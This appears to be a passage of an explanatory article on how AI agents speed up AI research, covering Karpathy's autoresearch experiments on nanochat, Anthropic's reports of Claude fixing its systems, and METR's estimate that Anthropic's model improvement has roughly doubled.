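Karpathy ran the agent for about two days on a 12-layer model. It tried roughly 700 changes and kept about 20, as gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports. He then applied those changes to a 24-layer model, and the time needed to match GPT-2's performance fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

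Some of the changes corrected oversights in Karpathy's program. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat’s leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026) mentions two. The attention operation lacked a scaling factor, which controls how strongly the model concentrates on a few words. One set of weights also lacked regularization, a penalty that keeps weights from growing too large.

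The records of another run, with 83 experiments and 15 changes kept, show what the rest of such a search looks like. The agent made these changes, among others:

- It halved the batch from about 524,000 tokens to 262,000, so the program could adjust the weights more often in five minutes.
- It limited most of the attention to nearby text, with a short window of 256 tokens, which reduces the arithmetic.
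- It lengthened the final part of training, in which the adjustments to the weights get smaller.
- It raised the learning rate, which sets the size of those adjustments, for the weights that represent individual tokens.

An engineer could have tried any of these. The agent's advantage was that it could try hundreds without supervision.

If all 20 changes in Karpathy's two-day run contributed equally, each made training about 0.6% faster. Together they saved a little less time than the average record in the NanoGPT speedrun. But nanochat already used Muon, one of the speedrun's inventions, so the agent had fewer improvements left to find than the first speedrunners did.

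The 24-layer result is the best evidence that the gains were real. An agent that tests 700 changes on the same text will keep some that helped only by chance, and those should not make a different model train faster. Karpathy called such improvements "fragile", according to adlrocha's *Auto-research*, and some gains from one session did not reappear in the next. The 24-layer model, which trains in under two hours, is still tiny. The same 11% saving would cut 11 days from a 100-day run, but this experiment doesn't show whether the changes would work at that scale.

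The search may not have saved computing time for nanochat itself. It made each training run 13 minutes shorter, so if the search occupied the same machine for 48 hours, Karpathy would need more than 200 runs to recover that time.

The five-minute limit also affects what the agent finds. In a trial by The New Guard, an agent ran 127 experiments on a laptop GPU, and only changes that made the model run faster helped. More sophisticated techniques all made the result worse. A slow chip processes little text in five minutes, so the run ends before techniques that help only later in training can improve the result. Changes found this way may suit short runs better than long ones.

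Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, tried autoresearch on one of the company's models. He reported a 19% performance gain after 37 experiments in one night, according to Fortune (2026). He had asked for better quality as well as more speed, so the 19% may not be a reduction in training time.

### Anthropic's account of repairs to its own systems

Companies also credit their models with work on the systems that serve customers. Google and Meta have reported speedups, but Anthropic's examples are mostly repairs. Anthropic says that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors in the company's API (the interface other programs use to access its models) by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years.

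The efficiency gained from a thousandfold reduction in errors depends on how common the errors were. If they had affected 1% of requests, and each failed request had to run again from the beginning, removing them would save about 1% of the computing. Anthropic doesn't give the original error rate. The company says the work might otherwise never have happened, so the four-year estimate doesn't represent four years of saved salary.

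In another case, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and little explanation. Claude tested settings one by one, found a debugging option that caused the crashes, and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two to three days. Chips that would have sat idle or repeated failed work could go back to training, but Anthropic does not say how much computing time this saved.

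### Task scores and the pace of development

Anthropic also tries to measure how much AI speeds up its development of new models. Its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of improvement in AI capabilities. In August 2026, four months after Mythos Preview's 52x result, the company said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

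The private version of that report was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company considered a higher value plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an estimate of at least 1.5x, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

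Several figures from inside Anthropic lie between the task score and the overall pace:

| What the figure measures | Date | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the small training program | April 2026 | about 52x |
| Employees' estimates of their own productivity with the best internal model | Autumn 2026 | about 12x |
| Code added per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | April to June 2026 | 8x |
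| Employees' estimates of their own output with Mythos Preview | March 2026 | about 4x |
| Pace of improvement in Anthropic's models | Since October 2025 | about 2x |

The 52x figure measures how much faster a program runs after Claude has worked on it, not how much faster Anthropic does research. Amdahl's law applies to research as well as to programs. If AI made part of the work 12x faster and had no effect on the rest, the overall pace would double only if the accelerated part had originally taken about 55% of the time.

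Some of the remaining time goes to experiments that have to run on a limited number of chips. People also have to review the code, and Anthropic says this became a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much of it.

Anthropic also tested how well its models choose what to try next. For 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, it asked the models to suggest a better step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's in 64% of cases. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

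Results on small problems can also fail to carry over. Anthropic gave Claude agents a research problem about using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to production-size models.

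Anthropic says that the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that it still implies a gain of more than 2x per researcher, provided that the code is as good and as concise as before. In one common economic model, for example, output is proportional to the square root of the amount of code times the square root of everything else, so eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

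Employees' estimates are weaker evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey with problems in its sample size and question framing. People may also compare their current work with tasks they would never have attempted without AI.

### METR's estimate of a doubling

METR staff then spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

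Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave between 1.1x and 2.9x, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and including other developers' models gave 1.4x. METR says the 1.4x figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR is confident that Anthropic had not started to increase its training compute more quickly, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8x, which is less than a doubling. But both the doubling and the 80% share are so uncertain that AI's true effect could easily be above 2x.

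Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Also, the benchmark trend measures how capable the models are, not how efficiently they train or run. A better training recipe would affect both, but a faster trend doesn't show how much computing AI has saved.

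The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, said that the model probably did not meet the threshold. The next day, however, Anthropic stated in a stock market filing that the company had met it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic based this decision on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to have, not on what it had observed in current ones. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold in July.

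On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor but might soon be able to. He announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable, with an exemption for safety and security work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself decides which work is exempt.
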